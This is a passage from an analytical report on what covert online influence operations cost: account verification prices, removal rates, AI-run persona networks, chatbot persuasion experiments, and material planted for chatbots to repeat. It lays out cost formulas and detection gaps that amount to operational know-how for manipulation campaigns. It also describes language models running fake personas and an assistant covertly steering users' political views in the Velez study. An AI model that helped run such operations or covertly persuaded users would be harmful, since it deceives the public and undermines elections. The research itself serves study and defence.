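Most platforms check a new account by texting a code to a phone number. Sellers with large stocks of numbers receive these codes for paying customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of one verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The index uses prices from a few large sellers at a time and gives more weight to prices with more stock available, according to COTSI's *Methodology*.

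The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The country figures are averages over many platforms, and the platform figures over many countries.

| Country or platform | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
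| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| X | $0.10 | $100 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $890 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $1,020 |

When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large seller but over 90% with another. If a seller also charges for failures, the cost of a working account is the price of a verification divided by the success rate. At the average American price of 26 cents, 1,000 working accounts would cost about $290 with the better seller and $1,240 with the worse one.

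Even at the higher price, the port contractor, who needs 200 accounts, would pay $248, or 1% of the $25,000 budgeted for accounts and personas. Making registration free would hardly change this campaign. The cost of registration isn't what limits it, or most other operations that run a few hundred accounts.

Local phone numbers for messaging apps are a partial exception. The researchers looked at account prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to the fact that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs numbers from the country holding the election, whereas a Facebook account registered in Russia can comment on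 American politics without most readers noticing. The price rises suggest that somebody was buying accounts for the elections, though they don't identify the buyers. The obstacle is small, since a 15% rise adds about $150 to the cost of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts.

These are open-market prices. Dek suspects that states often rely on their own infrastructure and outsource only some of the work to smaller sellers, so the index may miss much of what states spend.

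### Keeping it

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to find out how much of it the platforms remove. In its latest test, described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the centre put up 126 non-political posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025, and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. It identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the engagement, then checked what was left several weeks later.

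| Platform | Price of one account (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 test. Account prices rose on every platform over the same period, while the price of text fell quickly. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret higher account prices partly as a sign of stronger defences, but X fits this poorly because it had some of the cheapest accounts and one of the highest removal rates. Buyers may pay less for an account that will probably be gone in a month.

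The last column shows why buyers put up with such losses. VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, removed nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. A customer who only wants a post to look popular has already got what he paid for by the time the account disappears.

Personas are different, because an operator wants to keep them. Suppose that a platform removes a fraction d of an operator's N accounts every five weeks, that a new account costs a, and that the work of turning it into a persona costs b. Replacing the losses then costs

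N × d × (a + b)

every five weeks. Put the port contractor's 200 accounts on Facebook, where d is 0.39. The contractor loses 78 accounts every five weeks, or about 406 over the six months. New blank accounts cost €35 in total. If each persona takes four hours to build, at Musser's middle wage of $5.47 an hour, the lost work comes to about $8,900. Nearly all the cost of removal is therefore labour, which a model can reduce. A model that did nine-tenths of the work would bring the $8,900 down to about $890.

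A language model can't shorten the time an operation needs its accounts to last. At Facebook's rate, only about 8% of accounts would last six months, compared with about one in 7,500 at X's rate and 81% at TikTok's. An operator whose plan depends on years of posting therefore has a serious problem on X and hardly any on TikTok.

These survival figures depend on two unlikely assumptions, that the removal rate stays constant and that platforms remove carefully run personas as quickly as the accounts in the test. The bought accounts were mass-produced amplifiers that served many customers at once, mostly promoting cryptocurrency and other commercial material, and platforms probably remove the crudest accounts first. But the test was small and non-political, and platforms may look harder at accounts that post about an election.

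Reporting the accounts helped little. No platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts that the researchers reported.

Sellers also offered more expensive accounts that were already set up to buy adverts. The researchers used accounts they had bought to spend €130 on adverts, which drew 206,234 views and 200 likes. An account that buys adverts doesn't need followers or a believable history, because the operator pays the platform to distribute the message.

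### Five cents for a comment

The same market also sells comments, at about €10 for 200 according to the University of Cambridge. COTSI gives the NATO centre's 2022/2023 report as the source of that price. Each comment costs about 5 euro cents, including the use of an account to post from. That is roughly a ninth of the 44 cents Musser estimates for writing one post by hand.

A model can't save 40 cents on a comment that sells for five. Much of the gap between that price and Musser's 44 cents probably reflects quality, since a customer who buys 200 comments for €10 is unlikely to get 200 carefully written opinions. Wages explain some of it, since the commenters at Cyber Front Z cost only 7 to 11 cents a comment. Musser's formula therefore overstates the savings for bulk commenting, because it starts from too high a price. The 44 cents makes more sense for an operation that writes its own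 posts for its own personas.

Comments cost several times as much as likes or views. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, the previous edition of the test, attribute this to the labour involved. If they are right, language models should bring the price of comments closer to that of likes. There is some sign of this in the latest edition, where the researchers paid €121 for 17,442 comments on adverts, or 0.7 cents each. But an operator couldn't count on that price, because sellers delivered more than three times the number ordered on Instagram and almost none on Facebook or TikTok.

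### Personas that a model runs

A language model could remove the cost of paying people to run personas. Each persona needs someone to choose which conversations to join, write in a consistent voice and remember what the account has already posted. The Internet Research Agency's quota in 2014 was 16 accounts per person. At that rate, 100 personas need about six employees and 1,000 need over 60. Six employees would cost $6,000 a month at the wages the agency later paid on its American desk.

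This work can already be automated in a simple way. In the NATO test, GPT-4o wrote the posts for an invented character, an image model kept the character's face the same, and other software published everything. After the initial setup, nobody had to intervene on any of the platforms.

The networks that researchers have caught using such methods had many accounts and very small audiences.

| Network | Accounts | What the model did | Known audience |
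|---|---|---|---|
| "fox8", X, 2023 | 1,140 | Apparently wrote posts and replies | 74 followers each on average |
| US election network, X, 2024 | 686 | Wrote replies | 24 followers each on average, mostly fake |
| For-hire service, Facebook and X, 2025 | 100 | Wrote text and decided when to comment, like or share | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts |
| For-hire platform aimed at Malaysia, mainly X, 2026 | About 1,000 | Built the network's software, helped to run it and rewrote news | No evidence of reaching real communities |

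Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the first of these by searching Twitter (now X) for a phrase from ChatGPT's standard refusal message. The search returned thousands of accounts, most of them probably people discussing the chatbot. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, and those links led the researchers to all 1,140 accounts. The accounts posted stolen selfies and mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so they were closer to spam than to a political campaign.

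About 14 of each account's 74 followers were other accounts in the network, and nobody knows how many of the remaining 60 were real people. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. The study doesn't establish how the operators got them, but their ages illustrate a limit of language models, which can write a life story in seconds but can't change the date an account was opened.

The network also shows how a model affects survival, by removing the evidence in the wording of posts but not the evidence of coordination. The best software for detecting AI-written text couldn't distinguish the posts from those of real people, but the accounts' behaviour was much easier to recognise. They followed one another in unnaturally regular numbers, and two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of people who had discussed AI. Anthropic's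 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar giveaway in a separate network of about 70 fake news sites and over 250 commenting accounts. The sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

The election network had 686 accounts posing as American conservatives. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, counted over 130,000 posts between January and September 2024, all of them replies to real users. Writing that many posts by hand would cost about $57,000 at 44 cents each. With GPT-6 Luna it would cost about $9. Phone verification for 686 accounts on X costs another $69, so the writing and registration would now cost less than $100 in total. Setup and servers cost extra, and the accounts' appearance evidently took some effort, since many had banners that matched their profile pictures.

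Those posts drew 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes in total, or about one repost for every 53 posts. A typical post got several dozen views because the person it replied to was popular. The accounts never wrote back when somebody answered them. Such an account, which Linvill and Warren compare to a yard sign, can show a slogan to passing readers, but it doesn't build the relationships that make a persona valuable.

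Linvill and Warren also found no sign that X had suspended any earlier accounts from the network. The network's accounts apparently survived for months, even though X removed half of the bought accounts in the NATO test that year. Survival and influence are therefore separate problems, and an account may last partly because so few people notice it.

The for-hire service of 2025 came closer to replacing the staff. According to Anthropic's account, reported by The Hacker News (2025), a commercial operator used Claude to run 100 personas for at least four campaigns, on subjects including European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan politics. Claude wrote in each persona's voice and language. It also decided whether an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post, decisions that the Internet Research Agency paid its employees to make. The operator kept structured records of each persona's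 character and past activity.

The service aimed to build personas that would last rather than posts that would spread widely. Its accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, more than is documented for the other networks. But that figure counts contacts, which can be as slight as liking a stranger's post, so it doesn't establish that tens of thousands of people answered, followed or trusted the personas. The case is good evidence that a model can do the work of half a dozen employees, but it is weak evidence about what that work achieves.

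### What sellers promise

For-hire operators have a reason to exaggerate, as the Social Design Agency did. In a recent example, a technology company in Istanbul marketed the platform aimed at Malaysia as a "military-grade" system for political operations, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X, a fake news site, and profiles of voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude did much of the programming. The system's own dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures.

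Its customers could choose how many artificial views an account received, and one request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister. The company also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic placed the operation in the second category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign has spread, because it had posted on several platforms but showed no sign of spreading to real communities.

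A much larger network attracted attention in August 2026. X had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, of which 200 used AI-made content to stir up opposition to data centres, according to the automated summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026). Linvill looked for the accounts that had posted about data centres and identified at least 59, none of which had any engagement. He told Business Insider that X had probably suspended them before they could gather a following, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The network's operators could easily get accounts and text, but they could not keep the accounts long enough to reach an audience.

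### The swarm forecast

Some researchers expect this last obstacle to disappear. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of malicious swarms of AI agents, which are models that plan and act by themselves. They define these swarms as groups of agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need very little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

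Swarms could lower two quantities in the replacement formula. The agents would build and run each persona, so b would fall towards zero. They would also vary their language, timing and behaviour, which could make coordination harder to spot and so reduce d. One person might then run thousands of personas. The agents could map a community, join it, test many versions of a message, and stay for years at little extra cost. Schroeder and colleagues think that human labour made earlier operations, such as the Internet Research Agency's, more expensive, slower and less able to experiment. They think AI could lift those limits.

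The part of the forecast about labour is already coming true, judging by the service that ran 100 personas. There is much less evidence for the part about audiences. Several hundred accounts that ran for months in 2024 gained almost no genuine followers. This doesn't prove that a swarm would fail, because the operators may have used the models badly and the models of late 2026 are far better at long tasks. But a better model doesn't guarantee an audience, since people have limited attention and many real accounts already compete for it.

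Schroeder and colleagues describe a trend that could make swarms less effective. If AI-written posts flood social media, ranking algorithms and users may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. A new persona would then be less useful, even though it would be cheaper to make. An operator would do better to pay somebody who is already well known, as RT allegedly did through Tenet Media. The researchers present most of the harms as conditional and expect the outcome to depend on how platforms, markets and governments respond.

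*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea of AI swarms to Africa, distinguishes a swarm from an automated botnet, a set of coordinated fake personas, and a human-led campaign that uses AI. To count as a swarm, agents have to act on shared information and adapt to feedback with some autonomy. At the highest level the paper describes, they also change their own intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

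By that standard, the 2024 election network was a botnet with better text, because its accounts ignored every reply. The 2025 service had lasting identities and let a model make decisions, but the published account contains no evidence that its personas learned from results or revised their plans. The Malaysian platform was heavily automated, but much of its measurable output was artificial views. None of these cases clearly qualifies as a swarm, though a successful swarm would be the hardest to detect.

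Researchers have seen a change in where fake accounts post. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, contributed a comparison of older and newer ones to the NATO study. The older accounts mostly interacted with one another, while the newer ones place relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people are already reading. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra analysed 3,622 profiles in the discussion and classed 22% as fake. Outsiders can't easily check that figure, but the tactic makes sense for an operator who has a good model and no followers.

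### Raising the price

Governments can make accounts more expensive by regulating phone numbers. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID requirements. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the large banks of cards that sellers use. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers.

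But sellers in Russia continued to offer numbers from other countries. A national rule works best for WhatsApp and Telegram, where a foreign number looks out of place. An operator using Facebook or X can buy numbers wherever they are cheapest. X has begun to show which country an account comes from, which may make foreign accounts less useful. However, the University of Cambridge notes that many sellers offer ways around such labels.

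If every country raised the price of a verification from 10 cents to Japan's $4.93, the port contractor would pay about $3,000, or 3% of the campaign's budget, for its 200 original accounts and 406 replacements, instead of $61. The owner of 200,000 accounts would pay $986,000 instead of $20,000. Expensive phone numbers therefore hurt operations that depend on volume far more than one that runs a few hundred careful personas.

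Changing how platforms verify accounts may matter more than changing what verification costs. Meta's *The Promise of Silent Auth APIs* (2026) proposes replacing texted codes with verification through the mobile network operator. This could disrupt the existing market in codes, at least until sellers adapted. Meta argues for the change on general security and performance grounds, and nobody has yet measured its effect on influence operations.

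Platforms could also ask for proof that a real person is behind each account. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity signals among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they warn that millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. They suggest letting verified people post without revealing their names, repeating the verification from time to time, and charging a symbolic subscription fee.

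A fee of $1 a month per account would cost the port contractor $1,200 for 200 accounts over six months, which it could afford. Having to pay might be a bigger obstacle than the price, because a payment can link an account to a real identity, as the Indian fact-checkers saw when a voice-cloning service began to charge. A fee won't stop every operator. A few of the 686 accounts in the election network already had the blue tick that X gives to paying subscribers, and operators can also hijack accounts that real people have verified.

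## The cost of reaching people and changing their minds

An account that stays online and sounds like a fisherman still needs readers who live near the port. Political scientists divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, but an influence operation has to pay for both steps.

The cost of a changed mind was c/q, the cost of one exposure divided by the chance that it changes someone's mind. The first step is hidden inside c. If each attempt to reach somebody costs a, and a fraction e of attempts lead to an exposure, then c is a/e and a changed mind costs

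a / (e × q).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the port contractor pays $20 per 1,000 views for adverts inviting people to chat with a language model about the port, that one viewer in 100 accepts, and that one conversation in ten changes a mind. Each changed mind then takes ten conversations, which cost $20 in adverts and 50 cents to run the model, at 5 cents a conversation. A free model would save the 50 cents. Doubling the share of viewers who accept, or using a model twice as persuasive, would save about $10.

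### Chatbots against campaign videos

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put numbers on both reaching people and changing their minds. They ran two experiments with about 10,400 participants in total, then bought adverts to measure the cost of getting a voter to talk to a chatbot.

In the first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher whose undocumented students had excelled at school but couldn't afford college. The video had done unusually well in earlier research. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that such students should qualify for in-state tuition. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35, compared with a group that watched something unrelated. Among the 3,412 people who came back five weeks later, the effects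 were 0.21 and 0.20.

The chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human. This made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was, either immediately or five weeks later. A covert operator who passes a model off as a person may find it easier to start conversations, but on this evidence those conversations won't be more persuasive.

The second experiment replaced the long video with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage, where both the advert and the chatbot took the conservative side. The adverts and the chatbot were again about equally persuasive, with the adverts slightly ahead on the five-point scale. This experiment had no follow-up survey.

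Chatbots no longer tied with adverts in a 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, where they were about 1.5 times as persuasive as an advert on immigration. But a better model doesn't make it cheaper to find someone willing to talk to it.

### From $48 to $100 for each new supporter

The 2025 study estimated that cost in three ways. The researchers first spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk with a chatbot, and 55 people typed at least one message. A second set offered a $1 gift card for a conversation and brought in 102 people for $264.35, including the gift cards. They also recruited people on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

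In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video had raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points at once and 5 points after five weeks. The researchers used the 5 points, so 20 conversations win one lasting supporter. (They call this a vote, though what they measured was support for a policy in a survey.)

| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per new supporter |
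|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta adverts and $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents a conversation, or $1 of the $48 to $74. Nearly all the rest paid for people's attention.

The advert's effect is a hundred times smaller in the table than in the experiment because the researchers adjusted it for real life, where nobody tells viewers to pay careful attention. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the experimental effect would remain in a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose 1%, reasoning that experts tend to overestimate persuasion and that field studies usually find very little of it. Google's data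 put the price of the advert at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, while practitioners put it at $50 after the 2024 election. The $100 figure is based on the practitioners' price.

| Share of the effect that survives | At $50 per 1,000 views | At $8.10 per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $16 |
| 14% | $7.14 | $1.16 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $0.27 |

The chatbot therefore looks cheaper only under the assumptions least favourable to adverts. The comparison does not reduce the chatbot's effect, although people who came through Meta seemed less persuadable and less willing to engage than those on Prolific. If the chatbot kept only 14% of its effect outside the experiment, each new supporter would cost $343 to $529.

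Of the 102 people who took the $1 offer, 29 never typed a second message, whereas the typical participant in the experiments typed four. Counting only the 73 who continued raises the cost from $53 to about $73. But if newer models have increased the lasting effect 1.5-fold, as they have the immediate one, the original range falls to between $32 and $49.

These figures don't show which method is cheaper. The researchers are more confident that the chatbot is harder to scale, because people have to choose to talk to it. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, and talking to every one of them would win only 5,500 supporters. On Meta, only about 0.9% of the people who saw the $1 offer had a conversation of two messages or more. Showing it to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 supporters, for roughly $4 million if prices held. Prices probably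 wouldn't hold, and an unknown advertiser is likely to get a worse response than a university. YouTube estimates that a one-month campaign can reach 42 million people, which would win 21,000 supporters even with the 1% assumption.

### Who saw the Internet Research Agency's tweets

To avoid paying for each view, covert operations usually post messages and hope that people pass them on. The best measurement of who sees these messages comes from the 2016 American election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and again after the vote. They also collected the posts of every account those users followed, 1.2 billion in all, and looked for any from accounts that Twitter later identified as foreign operations.

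By the study's rough estimate, 32 million Americans had at least one of the Agency's posts in their feeds in the eight months before the election, mostly because an ordinary user they followed had retweeted it. But 1% of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. The typical respondent had no exposures in the last month of the campaign.

The Agency was trying to help Donald Trump, but most of the exposures also went to people who needed no persuading. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents did. During the final month, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Agency, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

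Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. The central estimate was that exposure had lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among them would come to roughly 0.16 points across the electorate, compared with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

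The study can't prove that the tweets had no effect. The researchers knew which posts were in a user's feed but not which ones the user read. Nobody had assigned the tweets at random, so the researchers could only compare people's answers with their own earlier ones. The results depend heavily on the few people with very high exposure, and they don't cover Facebook, where up to 126 million users may have had the Agency's content in their feeds.

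A null result in a survey of this size is also weak evidence about value for money. Twitter counted 288 million views of the Agency's posts between September and mid-November 2016. If the whole $2.3 million reported for the American campaign went on those views, each cost 0.8 cents. To match the YouTube advert's $100 per supporter, the Agency would have had to change one mind per 12,500 views, or about 23,000 in total. That is 0.05% of American Twitter users, far too few for 1,496 interviews to detect, so the findings are compatible with both a campaign that changed nobody's mind and one that was quite good value.

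Eady and colleagues suggest that the Agency's largest effect may have come afterwards, by convincing Americans that the campaign had worked, which weakened their trust in elections. An operation seeking this effect does not have to pay for exposure, because news coverage provides it.

### Whether falsehood was ever scarce

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) uses this kind of evidence to make a general argument about AI. More misinformation leads people to consume more of it only if there wasn't much before or they wanted a kind they couldn't find. Neither seems to be true. Misinformation is free and plentiful, most of it goes unnoticed, and the average internet user sees very little. People who consume a lot of it differ from everyone else in their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to it. AI also doesn't give people more time to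 consume it. The cost of reaching people is therefore the main constraint, and generative AI does little to lower it.

They make a similar argument about quality. A more convincing falsehood has no effect on people who never see it, and AI can improve reliable news as well. Since people see much more reliable content than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to make up the difference.

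After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects many people had predicted hadn't appeared. They also give evidence that persuasion is hard even for those who can pay for attention. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on online adverts at Google and Meta in the 2024 presidential election. Yet an analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. When researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. If the true effect of an advert is that close to zero, even the 1% in the YouTube calculation may be too high.

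This is a strong argument against the idea that cheap text will flood the public with falsehoods, but it is weaker as a prediction about any one operation. Attention is finite, so an operator can gain an audience only by taking attention from others, but some succeed, as CopyCop did with some of its fabricated stories. An operator who wants to stop a port doesn't have to change the overall balance of what people read. The argument also covers only falsehoods, and an influence operation can work without them.

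### Where writing may still be the scarce input

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with competitive news media. The most serious replies to their argument concern places that differ in these respects.

A fluent writer paid $1,000 a month costs one cent per potential reader in a language with 100,000 speakers, compared with 0.002 cents in a language with 50 million. A foreign operator may never have bothered with the smaller audience, or never found a writer. A model fluent in the language removes most of that cost, so groups that were too small to be worth a campaign become affordable targets. But models have generally had much less text to learn from in small languages, so they may not be fluent enough.

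Local topics are similar. The Agency's 4 posts a day were under 3% of the political posts that Eady and colleagues counted in the average feed. In a district without a newspaper, people near the port might see five posts a day about the port, and four more would make up nearly half of the total. The operator would still have to get into the groups where those people talk, and somebody there may ask an account posing as a fisherman which boat he owns. The model may also lack local knowledge, as older models did in the British study of election disinformation.

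In private chats, a message doesn't have to compete in a ranked feed, and it often comes from a friend. Researchers can't see most of these conversations, so low exposure on Twitter is weak evidence about exposure on WhatsApp. A model could hold thousands of these conversations at once. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention this possibility but set it aside as entirely speculative. It looked less speculative by 2025, when a commercial service was using Claude to run 100 personas. The obstacle is getting people to reply, since even with a dollar on offer, fewer than one in 100 people who saw the Meta advert had much of a conversation.

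### Material planted for chatbots to repeat

An operator can also try to reach people through the chatbots they already use. The operator publishes articles, hoping that a chatbot will find them in a web search or that an AI company will include them in its training data. A user who asks about the subject may then get the operator's claim from an assistant they trust, without visiting the operator's site. Language models help by making it cheap to fill hundreds of sites with original wording.

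The cost of an exposure depends on how many people ask a chatbot about the topic. If $10,000 of planted articles leads chatbots to repeat a claim to 10,000 people, each exposure costs $1. If only 100 people ask, each costs $100. The operator has little control over how many people ask. Planting should work best on obscure questions, where a chatbot finds few other sources, but few people ask them.

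Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot whose owner had told it to persuade, a more powerful tool than planted articles. They built an assistant with web search and a phone app, and paid 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances.

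Such openings were rare. After five weeks, the subject had come up in conversations with only a third of these participants. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end of the eight weeks, the figure had risen to 60%. The other 40% never received the message, even though they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

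The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A separate group used an unmodified assistant throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

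The missing 40% explain only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the people who heard about basic income, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them. That is less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that quietly favoured it. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant can therefore have a clear effect once the subject comes up.

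An outside operator has less control than Velez and colleagues did, since it can't tell the chatbot to raise a subject or to keep arguing. But someone who asks about a rumour may give the answer more weight than a remark they didn't ask for. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how rarely a given subject comes up than of how a planted answer affects the person who gets it.

### Adverts, influencers, media and recommendations

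The other routes to an audience differ in what the operator pays for and in how much of that a language model can supply.

| Route | What the operator pays for | What a model can save |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts | Every view | Making the advert |
| Influencers | Access to an existing following | Drafting scripts |
| Sympathetic media | Finding outlets and offering them stories | Writing, translating and pitching |
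| Recommendation systems | Many attempts, most of which fail | Most of the cost of each attempt |

Adverts are the most predictable route, because the operator can buy as many views as the budget allows, but prices vary widely. In the NATO centre's test, adverts cost about 63 euro cents per 1,000 views, compared with the $50 that American practitioners quoted for YouTube. The cheaper views were probably worth much less, since the test didn't need to reach voters in a contested election, and glimpsing a post is different from having to sit through a video.

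Tenet Media allows a rough comparison between influencers and adverts. RT allegedly spent nearly $10 million on it, which would have bought about 200 million advert views at $50 per 1,000. Tenet's commentators were better value only if they got more views than that or persuaded more people per view. It is plausible that they persuaded more people per view, because their audiences had chosen to listen to them.

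Sympathetic media can be the cheapest way to reach people, since the outlet already has readers and often charges nothing. A language model makes it much easier to offer a decent article to a hundred editors, as the Iranian operators did under the bylines of invented journalists. Editors can still say no, and outlets that accept almost anything may have few readers.

Recommendation systems can show an account's posts to people who have never heard of it, so each post has a small chance of reaching a very large audience. Suppose one video in 600 gets 4 million views, roughly as many as Operation Overload's one great success. If each video costs $50 to make, all 600 cost $30,000, or 0.75 cents per view of the successful one. If AI cuts the cost of a video to $1, the cost per view falls to 0.015 cents.

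Content accounts for nearly all the cost of this route, so cheaper content lowers the cost of an exposure almost in proportion. This is the clearest exception to the rule that AI doesn't change distribution costs. The odds in this example are only a guess, though, and they get worse as other people post more videos, because the platforms have the same number of viewers even when everyone can make 600 videos.

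### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

Open political campaigns combine cheap content with large distribution budgets. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 American midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the adverts.

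*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. By 11 October, the group had found 220 video adverts made at least partly with AI and $137 million spent on showing them to people, an average of about $623,000 a video.

Republicans say AI adverts are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Suppose a conventional advert costs $50,000 to film, an AI version costs $500, and the campaign spends $623,000 on promotion either way. Using AI cuts the cost of the advert by 99% but the total by only about 7%, from $673,000 to $623,500. The campaign could also make and test dozens of versions, which may be worth more than the saving.

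These totals are probably too low, because researchers miss adverts in which the AI is hard to spot, and no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose it. They find the adverts through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, then use a tracking firm's estimate of what each one cost to run, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By early September they had found 164 adverts, with estimated spending of just under $80 million. Spending on all political advertising had already reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so the AI adverts they identified made up less than 3% of the total.

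A domestic campaign can legally buy television time under its own name. A foreign operator who must stay hidden can make the same video for the same $500, but has far fewer ways to spend the other $623,000 on reaching people.

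## What operators use AI for, according to AI companies

A company that runs a language model can see what an operation's staff ask for help with day to day, which leaked budgets and market prices don't show. OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Besides writing posts, the people behind them used ChatGPT to translate a manager's instructions, write code, and draft reports to their superiors on how well a campaign was going.

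### From a banned account to a rating

An investigation can start with a suspicious account or a tip from another company. Investigators read what the users asked for and what the model wrote, then search the internet for the same wording to see who posted it and how many people reacted. The company bans the accounts and publishes a case study.

OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with some 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful got over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least successful got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

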